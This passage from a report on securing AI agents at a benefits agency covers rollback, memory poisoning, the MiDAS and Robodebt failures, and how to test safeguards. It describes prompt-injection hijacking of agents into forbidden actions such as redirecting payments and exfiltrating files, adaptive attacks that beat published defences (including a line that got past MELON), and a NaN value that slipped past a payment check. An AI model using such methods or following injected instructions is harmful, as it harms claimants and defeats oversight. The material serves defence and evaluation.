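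Restoring the agent's own state has another danger, because it does not reverse the agent's actions in the outside world. The agent may have no record of a payment it has already made, and pay again. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, interrupted 96 workflows at the worst moment, between an external action and the record of it. Recovery repeated or skipped the action in at least 90 of them. Giving each payment a unique reference number prevents repeat payments if the payment system refuses any number it has already received.

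Restoring an old snapshot can undo the stop. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that recovery may bring back a permission that someone has since revoked. The agency should therefore store its register of permissions separately from anything it restores. The same survey found that only 27 of 435 works on persistent agents offered any form of rollback.

In public reports from outside the laboratory, the recovery features of AI agents seldom worked fully. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 reports in which people had used such a feature in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome of the other ten was unclear. Rollback led to a full recovery in only one of the 15 reports that involved it. For instance, a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own recent work with it.

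These figures overstate how often recovery fails, because most of the reports come from websites where users post about faults and rarely about successes. Logs had the best results, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because people could use them to diagnose and repair the problem. None of the 38 products in practical use offered compensating actions for what an agent had done in outside systems, so a benefits agency will probably have to build its own.

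### Records, payments and leaked data

These methods work on some kinds of damage much better than on others.

| What the attacker did | How far the agency can reverse it |
|---|---|
| Changed a record | Fully, if the log has the old value and nobody has acted on the new one |
| Redirected a payment | Partly: the bank may return what is left in the account, and the agency can pay the claimant again |
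| Stole personal data | Not at all, though the agency can warn people and replace account numbers or passwords |
| Caused an arrest or an eviction | Not at all, though the state can release, rehouse or compensate the person |

Damage can become harder to reverse over time, which moves it down this table. A false address is only a wrong record until the agency posts a letter containing medical details to it, and stolen money is easier to recover before the thief moves it. An agency that can't reliably prevent the harms in the last two rows should not let the AI agent take the actions that cause them.

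### When the cause is in the agent's memory or training

Some agents keep notes from one task to the next. Suppose a hidden instruction in a letter makes the benefits agent save a note that a certain landlord's letters need no checking. Staff find the corrupted claims, restore the records and restart the agent. The note remains after the restart, so the agent again accepts that landlord's letters without checking them.

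Investigators first have to find the stored text that caused the harmful output. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes a method for tracing which stored texts led a model to a particular output. In tests on agents with poisoned memories, the attack rarely worked after the researchers removed the texts the method identified.

Removing bad notes without losing good ones is harder. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and language model, and only 56.1% of attempts removed the bad notes and kept the good ones. The more common problem was losing good notes. This also does harm, for example when an agent no longer has a record of which claimants need large print, and an agency that reports only whether it removed the bad notes would miss it.

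Restoring an earlier state of the memory avoids the search for individual poisoned notes. *ElephantAgent* (2026) saves the agent's state at each step in a form that an attacker can't secretly change. In each of ten trials, it restored the last state before the injected text, in a median of 1.8 seconds. The injected text was only a step or two old in these trials. If an agency found it three weeks later, restoring the earlier state would also erase three weeks of good notes.

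Copies make the repair even harder. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback has to cover everything derived from the bad item, such as summaries of it and models trained on it. It also notes that the repair can cover only the derived items that someone has found, so users and auditors need a way to reopen it.

Training data causes the same problem on a larger scale. If the customs service finds the smuggler's clean shipments in its data, deleting them does not change a model already trained on them. The service has to go back to a model trained before the first of those shipments, or train a new one without them. It can do this only if it has kept its old models and knows which data went into each. An agency can also poison its own training data by accident. If the benefits agency trained a model on last month's decisions, the 150 corrupted ones would be among its examples.

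The simplest protection is to give the agent no memory between claims. A benefits agent hardly needs memory, because the case record already holds what the next caseworker has to know.

### Correcting decisions that have reached people

Restoring a record does not tell a claimant that the refusal letter was wrong. The agency has to correct the decision itself:

1. Trace every case that the compromised version touched, including those that look correct.
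2. Suspend the adverse effects, such as stopped payments and debt collection, before checking who was right.
3. Notify the people affected, and any court, landlord or other office that acted on the decision.
4. Decide each case afresh, with a caseworker who doesn't see the agent's earlier answer.
5. Pay what the agency owes, and compensate people for losses such as late fees.

Suspension comes before review because review is slow. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes for each of the 30,000 cases, the work takes 7,500 hours, or almost four years for one person. If 6,000 of the cases ended in refusal or reduction, staff could review those first in 1,500 hours. All these figures are illustrative. Criminals may send imitations of the letters that ask for bank details, so the real letter should not ask for any. It should also extend the time limit for appeals.

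### MiDAS and Robodebt

Two government systems that failed without being attacked show how large such a correction can be. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that looked for discrepancies in claims and could accuse people of fraud without human review. The agency demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. Many people never saw the first notice because it went to an online account they no longer used.

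MiDAS made such decisions for almost two years. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. In all, about 40,000 people faced false accusations. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022, seven years after the automatic decisions ended, it agreed to pay a further $20 million in a settlement.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was larger. From 2015 to 2019 the government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and treated any difference from what they had reported each fortnight as a sign of overpayment. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could seem to owe thousands of dollars. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

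A settlement in 2020 provided for refunds, cancelled the remaining debts and added A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Money could not reverse all the harm. A Royal Commission heard from the families of young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

These corrections were easier than recovery from an attack in one respect, because both governments knew which rule had produced the bad decisions and could list the affected cases. After an attack, the bad decisions are mixed in with sound ones, and staff can list them only if a log shows which decisions came from the compromised version. An attack might also affect far fewer people. But both schemes ran for years in full view of the officials responsible, so an agency can't assume that it would notice a hidden fault sooner.

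### What appeals reveal and what they miss

People who lose money unfairly have a reason to complain, so appeals are one of the best ways an agency has to detect an attack. If appeals against refusals normally succeed 20% of the time and the rate suddenly doubles, the decisions have probably changed. But appeals arrive weeks late, and people who never saw the notice or don't understand it won't appeal.

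The agency also has to act on the results. In 2017 a member of Australia's appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a Robodebt debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government neither challenged the rulings in court nor changed the scheme, which continued for more than two years. The agency should therefore report each appeal it loses to the people who can stop the system, as well as to the caseworker who corrects the claim.

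If a hidden instruction makes the agent approve a false claim, nobody will appeal, because the fraudster has the money and no honest claimant notices a loss. The agency can find such cases only by checking for them itself, so it needs random audits in which a caseworker compares approved claims with outside evidence such as payroll records.

If an attacker corrupts ten of the agency's 2,000 daily cases, auditing 200 random cases a week gives a 63% chance (1 − 0.995^200) of including a corrupted case in the first week and about a 95% chance within three weeks. If the attacker corrupts only one case a week, the audit takes about a year on average to include one. Detection takes longer than these estimates, because the auditor also has to recognise that the case is corrupted.

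The agency can improve these odds by checking more of the cases a thief would value most, such as large awards and claims with a new bank account. It should keep part of the sample fully random so that attackers can't learn which cases to avoid.

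## Testing whether each safeguard works

Audits find a failed safeguard only after it has let through wrong decisions about real people. Tests can find it earlier, but they have to measure both how often attacks succeed and how much harm a successful attack does. An agent that can only save drafts may do little damage even if it follows one hidden instruction in ten, whereas one that can change any bank account could redirect payments on thousands of claims even if it follows only one in ten thousand. Most published tests of AI agents measure only how often attacks succeed.

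### The assume-breach test

Testers can answer the second question with an assume-breach test, which starts with the AI model already under the attacker's control, so nobody has to find a prompt injection that works. They replace the model's output with whatever an attacker would choose, then measure what the rest of the system allows. Alhindi did this on a small scale with the script that made every call the attacker wanted.

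Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, tested a single fixed output, a call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, carried out the call on a mock payment system. By default, LangChain checks that the tool exists and the call has the right form, but not whether the account number is allowed. ScopeGate, which compares account numbers with a list the operator wrote, blocked the same call.

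Mellafe Zuvic also tried 48 ways of getting past ScopeGate, such as putting invisible characters in an account number. An early version let through a payment whose amount was NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because the software checked whether the amount was above the limit, and that comparison is always false for NaN. After a correction, ScopeGate refused all 48. Few testers would think of trying NaN as a payment amount, so a test needs malformed values as well as plausible ones.

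At the benefits agency, the test might go as follows:

1. Build a copy of the service with the same software and permissions, but with invented claimants and a payment system that moves no money.
2. List the attacker's possible goals, such as redirecting payments, copying records, stopping a valid benefit or erasing the log.
3. Replace the model with a script that has the agent's credentials and makes the attacker's tool calls.
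4. Pursue each goal in several ways: all at once, slowly enough to stay under the caps, and in steps that look harmless separately.
5. Record which safeguard stopped each attempt. Then switch that safeguard off and try again, to find out whether another would have stopped it.
6. Send the copy's alerts to the staff who normally monitor the agent, without telling them about the test, and time their response.

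The figures in the table are illustrative examples of what the agency might record. Time to detection starts at the first harmful action. Time to containment runs from detection until the agent can no longer act, and time to recovery runs from containment until staff have repaired the damage.

| Goal | What stopped it | Records exposed | Money moved | People affected | Detection, containment, recovery |
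|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open 1,000 other claimants' records | The records system, at the first request | 0 | $0 | 0 | 1 minute, 2 minutes, none needed |
| Redirect payments, with the approval gate off | A cap of five changes an hour slowed it until staff stopped it | 20 | $20,000 | 20 | 3 hours, 1 hour, 2 days |
| Send each open claim to an outside server, with the network block off | Monitoring staff | 500 | $0 | 500 | 90 minutes, 30 minutes, impossible |

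In the second row, three of the four hours passed before anyone noticed, so a better alarm would save more money than a faster way of stopping the agent. Recording only that the attack succeeded would have hidden this. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that analyse databases, similarly measures how widely an attack's effects spread before converting the result into a success rate.

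### The US agent hijacking tests of January 2025

An assume-breach test can't measure how likely a breach is, so the agency also has to attack the real model. The result depends heavily on the attacker. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from January 2025 on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

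CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to design attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the benchmark's office tasks and tested them on the rest, so the attacks could not be fitted to the test tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's travel, messaging and banking settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know an agency's exact system.

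Repeating each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate, from 57% to 80%, across the five harmful goals CAISI picked. The average rose no higher because some goals were much harder to reach than others.

CAISI therefore also reported the results for each attack goal separately. The mildest goal was sending a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate required the agent to email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. Attacks aimed at stealing files rarely worked, but even one success would be serious. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was easy, and it was also serious because it makes many other attacks possible.

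A benefits agency needs the same breakdown, because an average attack success rate of 40% could mean 78% for adding a rude sentence to a draft and 2% for redirecting a payment, or the other way round.

### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations similarly tested twelve published defences (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

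The automated attacks all work in a loop. The attacking program writes candidate attacks, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to write better candidates. In one version, a language model rewrites the most successful attacks. In another, the attacking model is trained on its own successes and failures. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

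| Type of defence | Defences tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that emphasise the trusted text or resist harmful requests | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
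| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on the same benchmark. Attackers can do better still when they know how a defence works, as tests of MELON showed. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, MELON attributes them to a document. An attack designed without knowledge of this method succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacking program was given full details of MELON, it soon added a line telling the model to ignore the hidden instructions whenever it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

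The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues evaluated each one with the kind of test its developer had used. Some of the defences, such as Circuit Breakers, also address a different problem, users who try to get forbidden content out of a model. The attackers had advantages too, including plenty of computing power and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence score. A fraudster writing to a benefits agency wouldn't have that score and would have little idea which filter the agency used.

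The results show that an agency should give little weight to a supplier's claim of a near-zero attack success rate until it knows how hard the supplier tried to break the product. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". All twelve defences depend on how a model behaves or what it detects, so the results don't show that a payment system's block on unknown accounts would fail too.

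Human attackers are still worth hiring to test safeguards. On a selection of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers as a group succeeded in all of them.

### What later tests have added

Later researchers tested defences that enforce rules outside the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note that developers had tested these defences mostly against fixed attacks, the method that had already given misleading results for the twelve earlier defences. They attacked Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of privileges. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to defeat Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test was small, using one weak model and one style of attack.

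*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences using an automated attacker that adapts its attacks knowing only whether earlier ones worked. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. It succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent. The earlier study's 71% success rate against PIGuard does not contradict these results, because its attackers could see the filter's score and had far more computing power. A success rate means little without details of what the attacker knew and how many attempts it had.

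Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was less precise. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. For two kinds of more precise request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. The agency should therefore test with the requests its caseworkers type, including vague ones like "deal with this letter".

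The strongest automated attacker so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and copied one another's best attempts. With up to 320 attempts per scenario, the agents hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios, although attacks reused from Gray Swan's public competition had succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The agents made Gemini take only harmless actions, such as logging a false blood pressure reading, and the researchers had switched off Google's protections outside the model. A model may refuse harmful actions more often, so the 34% result doesn't show how often attempts at theft would succeed.

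Faults in the testing software can also make test results wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose reported attack success rate fell from 62.8% to zero after the researchers corrected the software. The earlier figure came largely from careless scoring and from attack text that had never reached the model. In the one attack that succeeded against a leading model in the same study, the agent's reply mentioned only the legitimate task. Testers should therefore confirm that the model received each attack, and check the records for its effect rather than relying on the agent's reply.

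Partial successes are especially hard to score. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two scoring methods to the same 14,560 runs. The rates of full success were close, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but the partial success rate was 2.0% under one method and 7.3% under the other. At the benefits agency, a clear rule would help, such as counting an attack as successful if any field in the claim changes.

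### What a test without failures proves

Suppose testers run 300 attacks and none succeeds. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n, where p is each attack's chance of success. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If all 300 attacks fail, the upper limit on the safeguard's failure rate, p, is about 1%. The safeguard may be perfect, or it may fail as often as once in a hundred attacks. At that rate, if ten hostile documents a week reached the benefits agency, about five attacks a year would succeed. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the testers would need to run 3,000 attacks without a success. If one of the original 300 had succeeded, the limit would be about 1.6%.

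By this formula, ScopeGate's 48 refusals are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. Mellafe Zuvic also had a language model attack ScopeGate, with the model shown ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the model's unauthorised calls, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

The formula assumes that trials are independent and drawn at random from the attacks the system will face, which is rarely true of security tests. A deterministic safeguard always gives the same answer to the same call, so sending one call 300 times counts as a single trial. Testers learn more by testing every rule and the values around each limit, such as payments of $999.99, $1,000 and $1,000.01, as well as invalid values such as a payment of NaN.

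Attackers search for whatever works instead of choosing attacks at random. Kurakin and colleagues had two weaker models attack Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts in each, and neither succeeded once. Treating one model's 15,000 failures as independent trials would put the success rate below 0.02%, but the strongest attacker succeeded in 13 of the same 100 scenarios with the same number of attempts.

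*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports no success in 15,000 attacks, in this case against ordinary code that checks a model's answers for leaked secrets. All the tested defences that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The count of 15,000 is no better evidence here than it was for Gemini. The code deserves more trust because an attacker can't change its rule with a prompt, though a secret in a form the code doesn't recognise might still get through.

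An agency should therefore repeat its test attacks whenever it changes the model, the tools or the permissions, and when a much stronger attacking model becomes available. The 3 ÷ n rule works better for things that vary at random, such as whether a caseworker notices a false figure.

### Planting known bad cases

An agency can measure how well people catch attacks by staging simulated ones and counting how many they stop. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has done this at airports for years. Its page *Covert Testing* describes Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of bombs and bomb parts to the X-ray images of real carry-on bags. The pictures appear at random times, and the screener has to spot them. In another test, undercover staff try to carry weapons or imitation bombs through a checkpoint.

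The government keeps screeners' detection rates secret, but public findings show that the testing itself sometimes worked badly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that airports' reports of the projected-image results were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of software problems. The TSA had not analysed the results it did have for national trends. In 2015 it had also concluded that one of its undercover programmes produced unreliable results, with pass rates that were probably higher than screeners' real performance. It then hired a contractor to run independent checks.

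Three years later, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by headquarters staff, about 15,600 in all. It concluded that the TSA still couldn't ensure the quality of its security operations office's undercover tests. Another TSA office ran better tests. Since 2015, that office had submitted nine security weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, but by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none. Finding an office to take responsibility for a weakness took up to seven months.

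This is a reason for the benefits agency to have outsiders run the tests, record results automatically, and give each weakness an owner and a deadline. The outsiders could create claims for invented people, some with a hidden instruction and some with a draft that contradicts the payslip. These claims would go into the ordinary queue. After a caseworker decided one, software would remove it before any money is paid and tell the caseworker that it was a test.

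The agency should also plant fake account changes at the approval gate to test whether caseworkers telephone the claimant or just tick the box saying they did.

Planting only a few cases gives an imprecise estimate of how often caseworkers catch them. If they catch 15 of 20, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could be between about 51% and 91%. If they catch 150 of 200, the range narrows to about 69% to 81%. If the agency planted ten cases a week, it would reach 200 in 20 weeks.

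Ten planted cases a week is only one case in 1,000. Planting many more would make caseworkers look more alert than they are, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones (the low-prevalence effect). The agency should also count how many genuine claims the same caseworkers wrongly stop, because otherwise a caseworker who stopped every claim would get a perfect score.

### Fallback drills and timed restoration

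The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. They also suggest chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. Testers can apply the same idea to a fallback by switching off the agent on an ordinary working day without warning the staff.

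Suppose the benefits agency does this for four hours. About 1,000 cases arrive in that time, and the plan assumes that caseworkers can decide 200 of them by hand, or 2,000 a week. If they decide only 120, the real capacity is about 1,200 a week, and the agency has to plan for a larger backlog. A four-hour test can also overstate capacity, because people can work faster for an afternoon than for two weeks.

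The people running the drill should record how long staff take to notice the problem, how long it takes to make the first manual decision, and how many manual decisions are wrong. They should also record what else stopped working, such as the caseworkers' own logins. Some drills should begin on a Friday evening, when fewer people are at work.

A drill harms some claimants a little. In this example 880 cases would wait, and the agent, which can handle 2,000 extra cases a week, would need about two working days to clear them. The agency can reduce the harm by drilling one office at a time and exempting urgent claims. A senior official who knows about the drill should be able to end it at once. The agency should probably announce the first few drills, since the most obvious faults will show up even when staff expect a drill.

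Testing rollback requires timing how long staff take to restore corrupted records. Testers run three weeks of simulated work on the copy of the service, during which a script corrupts 150 of 30,000 cases. They then give staff the logs and backups they would have after a real attack, but not the list of corrupted cases. When staff finish, the testers compare the repaired records with the correct ones.

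*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores a recovery on whether it fixed the problem, how quickly it contained the threat, what else it damaged and how efficiently it worked. If staff repair 141 of the 150 cases in a day but erase 400 sound decisions, the recovery has done more damage than the attack.

If an agent has a memory, testers also need to check whether an attacker's rule still affects its decisions after a rollback. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests separately whether such a rule stays in an agent's memory and whether it changes a decision in a later session. Testers can check a rollback the same way, by planting a rule about a certain landlord, restoring the agent, and then giving it a new letter from that landlord. The letter is useful because a search of the memory for the rule's original wording could miss a paraphrase.

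Recalling money and letters is harder to test on a copy of the system. The agency could send a small payment between two of its own accounts at different banks and time the recall.

### Comparing with the service without AI

Caseworkers accept forged payslips too, so an agent that sometimes fails may still be an improvement. To find out, the agency can send a random tenth of ordinary claims to caseworkers who work without the agent, and plant the same frauds in both queues. The selection needs to be random because staff would probably send the hard claims to the caseworkers.

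It also helps to run the agent without its safeguards on the test copy, which shows what the safeguards contribute and what they cost. With illustrative figures, the comparison might look like this:

| Measure | Caseworkers alone | Agent without safeguards | Agent with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time to a decision | 12 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| Planted frauds paid, per 100 | 25 | 40 | 15 |
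| Honest claims wrongly refused or held, per 1,000 | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Cases finished without a caseworker | 0% | 90% | 70% |

Here the safeguards add a day's delay and send a fifth of all cases back to staff, but the service is still ten days faster than it was without AI and pays fewer fraudulent claims. It also refuses or delays ten more honest claimants in every 1,000 than caseworkers would, or 100 more people a week. It is up to the agency's leaders to decide whether that is acceptable, and they need these figures to do so.

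The column without safeguards also keeps testers from crediting a product with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any product tested with that attack on that model would have looked excellent.

Usefulness has to be measured without attacks, because the agent is rarely under attack. Ma and colleagues found that the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI each cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they also removed harmless text that the agent needed. DRIFT, which restricts an agent to a plan based on the user's request, lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate from 70.2% to 45.6%. A similar drop at the benefits agency would send about 2,500 more cases a week to caseworkers. Progent lowered the completion rate by at most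 seven percentage points.

To find out which safeguard causes a problem, testers can process ordinary claims with the safeguards switched on one at a time. They should look at the worst delays as well as the typical one. A filter that cleared almost every payslip in a second but held all foreign-language ones for a week would barely change the typical time to a decision.

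## Estimating the harm that remains when safeguards are combined

Tests give the benefits agency a failure rate for each safeguard, but its leaders have to decide whether the agent is safe enough to run with all of them in place. To decide, they need an estimate of the residual harm, the harm still expected from attacks after every safeguard has acted. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the US research organisation MITRE, notes that an organisation must accept, transfer or ignore the remaining risk, or manage it in some other way, such as contingency planning.

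### The formula

expected residual harm = attempts × chance of hijack × chance that each later safeguard fails × loss per success × share not recovered

Each later safeguard's chance of failure is conditional, meaning it applies only to attacks that got past the earlier safeguards. The table gives illustrative figures for attacks that try to redirect a payment.

| Term | Meaning | Figure | What remains |
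|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Hostile documents that reach the agent | 1,000 | 1,000 documents |
| Chance of hijack | Share that make the model follow the attacker | 2% | 20 hijacks |
| Separation fails | Share of hijacks that still produce a request to change an account | 10% | 2 requests |
| Reviewers fail | Share of those requests that reviewers approve | 50% | 1 theft |
| Loss per success | Money diverted by each theft | $1,000 | $1,000 |
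| Share not recovered | Money the bank can't return | 30% | $300 |

At ten hostile documents a week, the $300 is the expected loss over about two years.

The agency has to measure these rates on its own system, because a figure for the model alone can mislead. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested two web agents, each with two models. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points in one agent and by less than one point in the other.

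### Safeguards that share a weakness

The reviewers' 50% catch rate is the easiest figure to get wrong. The two attacks that beat separation might do so because they contain a convincing reason for the change, which could also persuade the reviewers. If the reviewers catch only 10% of such attacks, 1.8 thefts go ahead on average, and the residual harm is 1.8 × $1,000 × 0.3 = $540 instead of $300.

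Testing the reviewers alone could hide how rarely they catch hijacks that get past separation. If testers showed the reviewers all 20 hijacks, the reviewers might catch, on average, 9.8 of the 18 that separation stops anyway and 0.2 of the two that beat it. That is 10 out of 20, so the testers would correctly report a 50% catch rate. But almost all the catches would be attacks that never reach reviewers in practice.

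Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gives the chance that all of them fail only if they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several stacked techniques have a one in ten billion chance of all failing, assuming independence. Yang (2026) tested that assumption in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 560 proposed agent actions that a safeguard should block. The safeguards were a set of 174 text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges.

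| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second language model therefore added much less protection than multiplying the failure rates predicts, and Yang found no clear advantage in using models from different companies. The rules and the model seemed to miss different actions, but there was too little data to establish that their failures are independent, and nobody was adapting attacks to beat both. Even a safeguard that fails independently can be too weak to help much. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in one set about cloud systems, which they weren't written for.

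Yang also found that one model missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if a referral to a human reviewer counts as a catch, but 9.8% if it doesn't. The benefits agency should count as catches only the share of referrals in which its reviewers stop the attack.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if similar AI models write, defend and test software, the models may all miss the same flaws. The agency should therefore combine safeguards that use different evidence, then test them together.

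### What an average hides

So far the estimate covers only stolen payments. Suppose that one in 2,000 of the attacks that beat separation also finds a way to copy 100,000 claimants' records, and that each leaked record costs $100 in notifications, support and compensation. With two attacks beating separation, the chance of a leak is 0.1% and its expected cost is

0.001 × 100,000 × $100 = $10,000

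The expected total is now $10,540, but the agency will almost certainly never lose an amount close to that. In 999 cases out of 1,000, there is no leak and thefts cost a few hundred dollars. In the remaining case, the agency loses $10 million and a criminal obtains many people's home addresses.

The agency should therefore report both the expected loss, here $10,540, and the worst plausible loss, here about $10 million. The worst plausible loss is the largest loss that the agency's evidence can't rule out, and an assume-breach test helps to find it.

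Simulation can show the range of possible losses. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI helps criminals carry out cyberattacks. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts by each, the chance of success and the damage. Experts gave a range for each quantity. Software then repeatedly drew a value from every range and calculated the total, which produced a spread of possible losses. This method is called Monte Carlo simulation. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet, but argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

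### Which safeguard matters most

Halving any term in the formula halves the result, so the formula alone can't show where to spend money. The agency has to change each input by an amount it could realistically achieve and compare the results. The table starts from the $540 estimate, in which reviewers catch 10% of the attacks that reach them.

| Change (illustrative) | Expected theft loss | Expected leak loss | Worst plausible leak |
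|---|---|---|---|
| None | $540 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| The model is hijacked 1% of the time, not 2% | $270 | $5,000 | $10 million |
| Separation stops 99% of hijacks, not 90% | $54 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Reviewers catch 50%, not 10% | $300 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| The bank returns 90%, not 70% | $180 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| The records system releases at most 100 records | $540 | $10 | $10,000 |

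Better separation reduces theft the most, but only the limit on records reduces the worst plausible leak. The agency should also vary the inputs it is least sure of. The one-in-2,000 chance of a leak is little more than a guess. If it were ten times higher, the expected loss would rise by $90,000, whereas a tenfold increase in the theft estimate would add less than $5,000.

Improving one safeguard doesn't always improve the combination. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which reduced the share of dangerous actions missed by the full set of rules from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the new rules stopped nothing that had got past any group of three language models, because the models already caught the actions that the new rules caught.

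An agency without reliable rates can compare safeguards with rough scores. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small booking business that uses an OpenClaw agent to answer customers' email. In one scenario, a customer hides instructions in an attachment to steal other customers' data, and the risk score is 9, or very high. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access left the score at 9, because the agent could still send the data by email or in an image link. The score fell to 3 only when the business both restricted whom the agent could email and removed such links.

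Van hamme and colleagues score each stage of an attack by its easiest route, since an attacker will look for it. They acknowledge that the scores depend on expert judgment and may understate the risk when several moderately difficult routes combine.

### The harm that safeguards cause

The agency also has to subtract the harm that safeguards do to honest claimants from the harm they prevent. With separation alone, two thefts would go ahead and cost a total of $600 after recovery. Reviewers who catch 10% of thefts would save the agency $60 on average. If they also wrongly refuse 0.5% of the 20,000 genuine changes of account over the same two years, they would harm 100 people. At $30 each for late fees and extra phone calls, those refusals would cost claimants $3,000.

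On these figures, the review does far more harm than good against hidden instructions. It also stops ordinary fraud, such as forged letters, so it may still be worthwhile, and the agency should count those savings before deciding. The agency could also replace a weak review with phone calls that catch more attacks.

Each added safeguard makes it more likely that an honest request will be blocked. As Yang points out, an attack succeeds only if every safeguard misses it, but a single safeguard can stop an honest request by mistake. If separation wrongly blocks 1% of changes and reviewers wrongly refuse 0.5%, together they can stop up to 1.5%. Some of this harm is hard to express in dollars. For example, a person who waits two extra weeks for a first payment may have to borrow from a lender they can't repay. The agency should therefore report the number of people delayed or refused next to the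 dollar figures.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The formula treats each safeguard as a barrier that either works or fails, but harm can also occur when every part works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for harm of this kind. Analysts take four steps:

1. They list the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
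2. They draw who or what controls each part of the system, through which actions and with what feedback.
3. They ask when each action would be unsafe, for example if it came too late or not at all.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe action.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend STPA for AI agents because security risks often come from interactions between parts rather than from one flaw.

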